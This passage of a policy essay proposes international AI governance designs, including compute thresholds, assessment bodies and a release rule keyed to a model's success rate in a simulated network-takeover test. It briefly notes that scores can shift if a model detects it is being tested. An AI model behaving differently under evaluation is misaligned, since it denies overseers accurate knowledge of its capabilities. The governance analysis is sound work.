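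Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, which sets out the theory behind this work, holds that the danger of crossing a known threshold is enough to enforce an agreement when the benefit of avoiding it is very high. For AI, nobody can say where the threshold for losing control lies, or even give a range with probabilities. In the Magdeburg game, a scientific panel that narrowed the threshold's range from 100–200 to 140–160 would have removed four-fifths of the uncertainty, a major scientific achievement, but the players would have been no safer.

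Students playing for €15 are a poor model of a cabinet. The players were also equals, while two countries build most frontier AI. But the experiments give a reason to doubt that better science alone will produce restraint. They also give a weaker reason for hope, since Hurlstone and colleagues note that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

### What carries over from fisheries

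Regular advice is the easiest feature to copy, and the AI bodies have nearly done so. Mackerel advice comes out every autumn because governments are about to set quotas, but an annual AI report has few annual decisions to inform. One such decision could be the review of legal thresholds based on training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act puts models above 10^25 calculations in its highest-risk class of general-purpose systems and lets officials revise the figure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites one proposal for governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review such a threshold, and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. Either would give an advisory body a deadline for advice on the threshold.

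Joint data gathering is harder for AI than for fisheries because companies own frontier models, whereas nobody owns fish until they are caught. Open models avoid this problem, but they lag behind the frontier. For closed models, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) suggests that trusted intermediaries could collect test results and usage figures from companies, then filter, combine and anonymise them before publication. Companies would need a reason to report accurately, such as a legal duty to report combined with protection from liability for what they disclose. An intermediary of this kind would contribute more to the next International AI Safety Report than many additional reviewers would.

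The reference points used in the other cases have only a rough equivalent in AI, which is training compute. Compute is easy to count and tends to rise with capability, so it works as a first filter, but it is much less useful as a measure of danger. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations each year, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, a ten-thousand-fold range. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) finds that some researchers favour compute thresholds, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside other measures.

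### A rule for AI, and where it breaks

The most valuable lesson from fisheries is to agree on a rule in advance, because governments can then settle the formula before they know whom it will hurt. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes a similar approach in famine monitoring, where aid can follow once a country passes a set level on a five-step scale of food insecurity. For AI, Bommasani briefly gives the example of a possible law requiring extra cybersecurity safeguards for AI agents that score highly on CyBench, a set of hacking tasks.

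A fuller version might use the simulated takeover of a company network on which the British institute tested Mythos Preview. Institutes in two countries would run the test many times and calculate the 95% interval for the model's long-run success rate. The rule would then name the safeguard:

| Interval for the success rate | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 10% | General release |
| Neither entirely below 10% nor entirely above 50% | Vetted customers only, with logs of use |
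| Entirely above 50% | No outside access until testers have tried and failed to get an attack past the safeguards |

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gave an interval of 7–65%, so under the rule it would have gone to vetted customers. So would the newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10, and a model that failed all 10, because that model's true success rate could still be as high as 31%. A model with no successes would need at least 36 attempts to qualify for general release.

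Doubt therefore counts against release here, just as the margin above the mackerel's lower limit counts against fishing. Whether it should is a political question, because a panel can work out the interval but governments have to choose which end of it to act on. Scholefield and colleagues describe the two sides. Luca Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade the public and policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to produce evidence of safety.

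The rule has serious weaknesses. It measures success in a simulation, which is only a stand-in for harm, whereas mackerel managers measure the spawning fish they want to protect. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The score can also change with the choice of puzzles, or if the model detects that it is being tested.

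The speed of AI progress causes a different problem. Each time models mastered the test and testers replaced it, governments would have to agree on new cut-offs. By then each government would know which of its companies stood to gain, so they would lose the main advantage of agreeing in advance.

The testers would also need access to the model. Outside the EU, a developer that disliked the rule could usually submit an early version, or none at all.

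The lack of past disasters is the hardest gap to fill. Scientists could base the mackerel's lower limit on decades of records, whereas the 10% and 50% in the sketch are guesses. Nobody knows how much real damage to expect from a given success rate in a simulation, because there has been so little damage to compare. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models are the beginning of such a record for hacking, but a record of loss of control long enough to calibrate a rule would mean that a catastrophe had already happened.

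Hacking is therefore the sensible place to try a rule first. Failures there are frequent, mostly survivable and visible to the victims. Governments could still override the rule, as they did with the tuna formula, but they would have to do so publicly.

### Rival designs

If the AI bodies lack data, a decision to inform and consequences for ignoring them, a different design might supply some of these. The earliest detailed proposal comes from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's Oxford Martin School held in July 2024, before the UN panel existed. Pouget and colleagues concluded from the workshop that no single assessment could serve everyone. Covering many subjects attracts countries that care more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, but it makes a report slow and vague. Government involvement brings political support but reduces independence, and peer-reviewed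 research is reliable but out of date.

They therefore proposed two. The UN would run a broad assessment over several years, with governments closely involved as they are at the climate panel. Independent scientists would write a separate yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The two would share some advisers and hold joint events, but neither would wait for the other. For the yearly report they compared three hosts:

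| Host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, already publishes respected yearly reports on the economy, but China could hardly join as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, is less politically contentious, but it depends on project funding and would have less influence with companies. The network's "strong" rating for resistance to politics looks too high now that the United States has become a marginal participant.

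The world did get two assessments, though they differ somewhat from these two. The UN panel is broad, but scientists control its text and it reports every year. Pouget and colleagues had warned that this combination could dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The warning looks partly right. Only part of the panel's 45-page first report covers frontier risk, and governments are free to dismiss it. But a process like the climate panel's would probably not have produced a brief on the Hugging Face attack within about two months, and it would have given every government a chance to stall.

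Alternatively, each country could assess its own risks and the UN could combine the results. Global Observatory points out that the World Health Organization already does this for epidemics and the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear safety. National bodies know their own countries' laws and hospitals, and a ministry that has written an assessment is more likely to act on it. But reports would be late and uneven, and the UN would need to give firm central guidance to make them comparable from one year to the next.

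National reporting would leave an obvious gap on frontier risk, because nearly all the developers are in a handful of countries. If the United States and China sent reports with little detail, the other 191 countries could not make up for them. National reporting would be much better at showing who is exposed. Countries don't need a developer's permission to count the hospitals and power companies that rely on AI agents, and most could at least begin.

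Scientific societies could act without waiting for governments. Bommasani argues that the International AI Safety Report gathers evidence well, but that nobody organises the discussion through which scientists might come to agree. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, take this on. It could set up a standing working group, invite papers that try to resolve conflicting results, and hold debates with surveys before and after.

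Critics reply that a conference should stay out of politics and that AI researchers disagree too deeply. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed at first, and that people who differ about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. A harder problem for him is that the conference relies heavily on the AI industry for funding. Still, the surveys would be cheap, and they would show how many experts hold each view about loss of control, which neither international panel publishes.

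Other designs give the body power over developers. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which any developer that trains a model above a set amount of compute must accept audits of the model, its security and the company's management. A network of AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Some of the plans they review go further and allow only a joint international laboratory to build the largest models. Scholefield and colleagues argue that national law is too weak because harm crosses borders, competing countries are tempted to neglect safety, and the supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance will take cooperation.

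This design supplies the penalty from the two-state example, which an advisory body lacks. It would also end the separation between judging evidence and making rules, which Velasco and colleagues regard as the source of a panel's credibility. One organisation can do both jobs if different people do each, as in the tuna commission. But the present network of institutes has no powers and no Chinese member, and the US government has said it will not cede authority over AI to international bodies. An institute that could halt a company's work would also need much better tests than today's. The British institute wrote in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

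Chinese institutions have meanwhile backed a framework centred on the UN. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that governance is fragmenting and that export controls leave less room for cooperation. It also mentions China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. The researchers behind the rival designs appear to talk to each other more than their governments do. The paper's two leaders were Yi Zeng, who sat on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who is also one of Pouget's co-authors.

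### Does advice without enforcement delay action?

People who want binding rules can object that all the purely advisory designs let governments feel responsible without changing what they do. A minister who commissions an assessment appears to be acting, and can answer any demand for a law by saying that the next edition is due soon. Companies can give the same answer. The climate panel has reported since 1990, and in 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg observed that greenhouse gas concentrations were still climbing after more than two decades of diplomacy.

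The charge holds only if governments would have acted sooner without the advice, and there is little sign of that. Mackerel states overfish because they cannot agree on shares, and they would still disagree without ICES. The EU and California both passed AI laws while Bengio's team was writing its reports, so the reports did not hold them up. When governments did impose costs on each other, over tuna and ozone, they cited the scientists' findings as justification.

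The objection is much stronger when a decision has to wait for a report, as the dispute over the climate panel's timetable shows. The ozone treaty avoided this problem by setting its first limits before its panels reported, so a late or inconclusive report would have left those limits in place.

An AI agreement could copy that order. A duty to test models before release, or to report serious incidents, would begin on a set date, and governments would use the panel's findings to tighten, loosen or drop it. Nobody could then avoid the duty by delaying the report. But a useless rule might stay in force for a year or two before the evidence showed it was useless, which is tolerable for a duty to test and much harder to accept for a ban.
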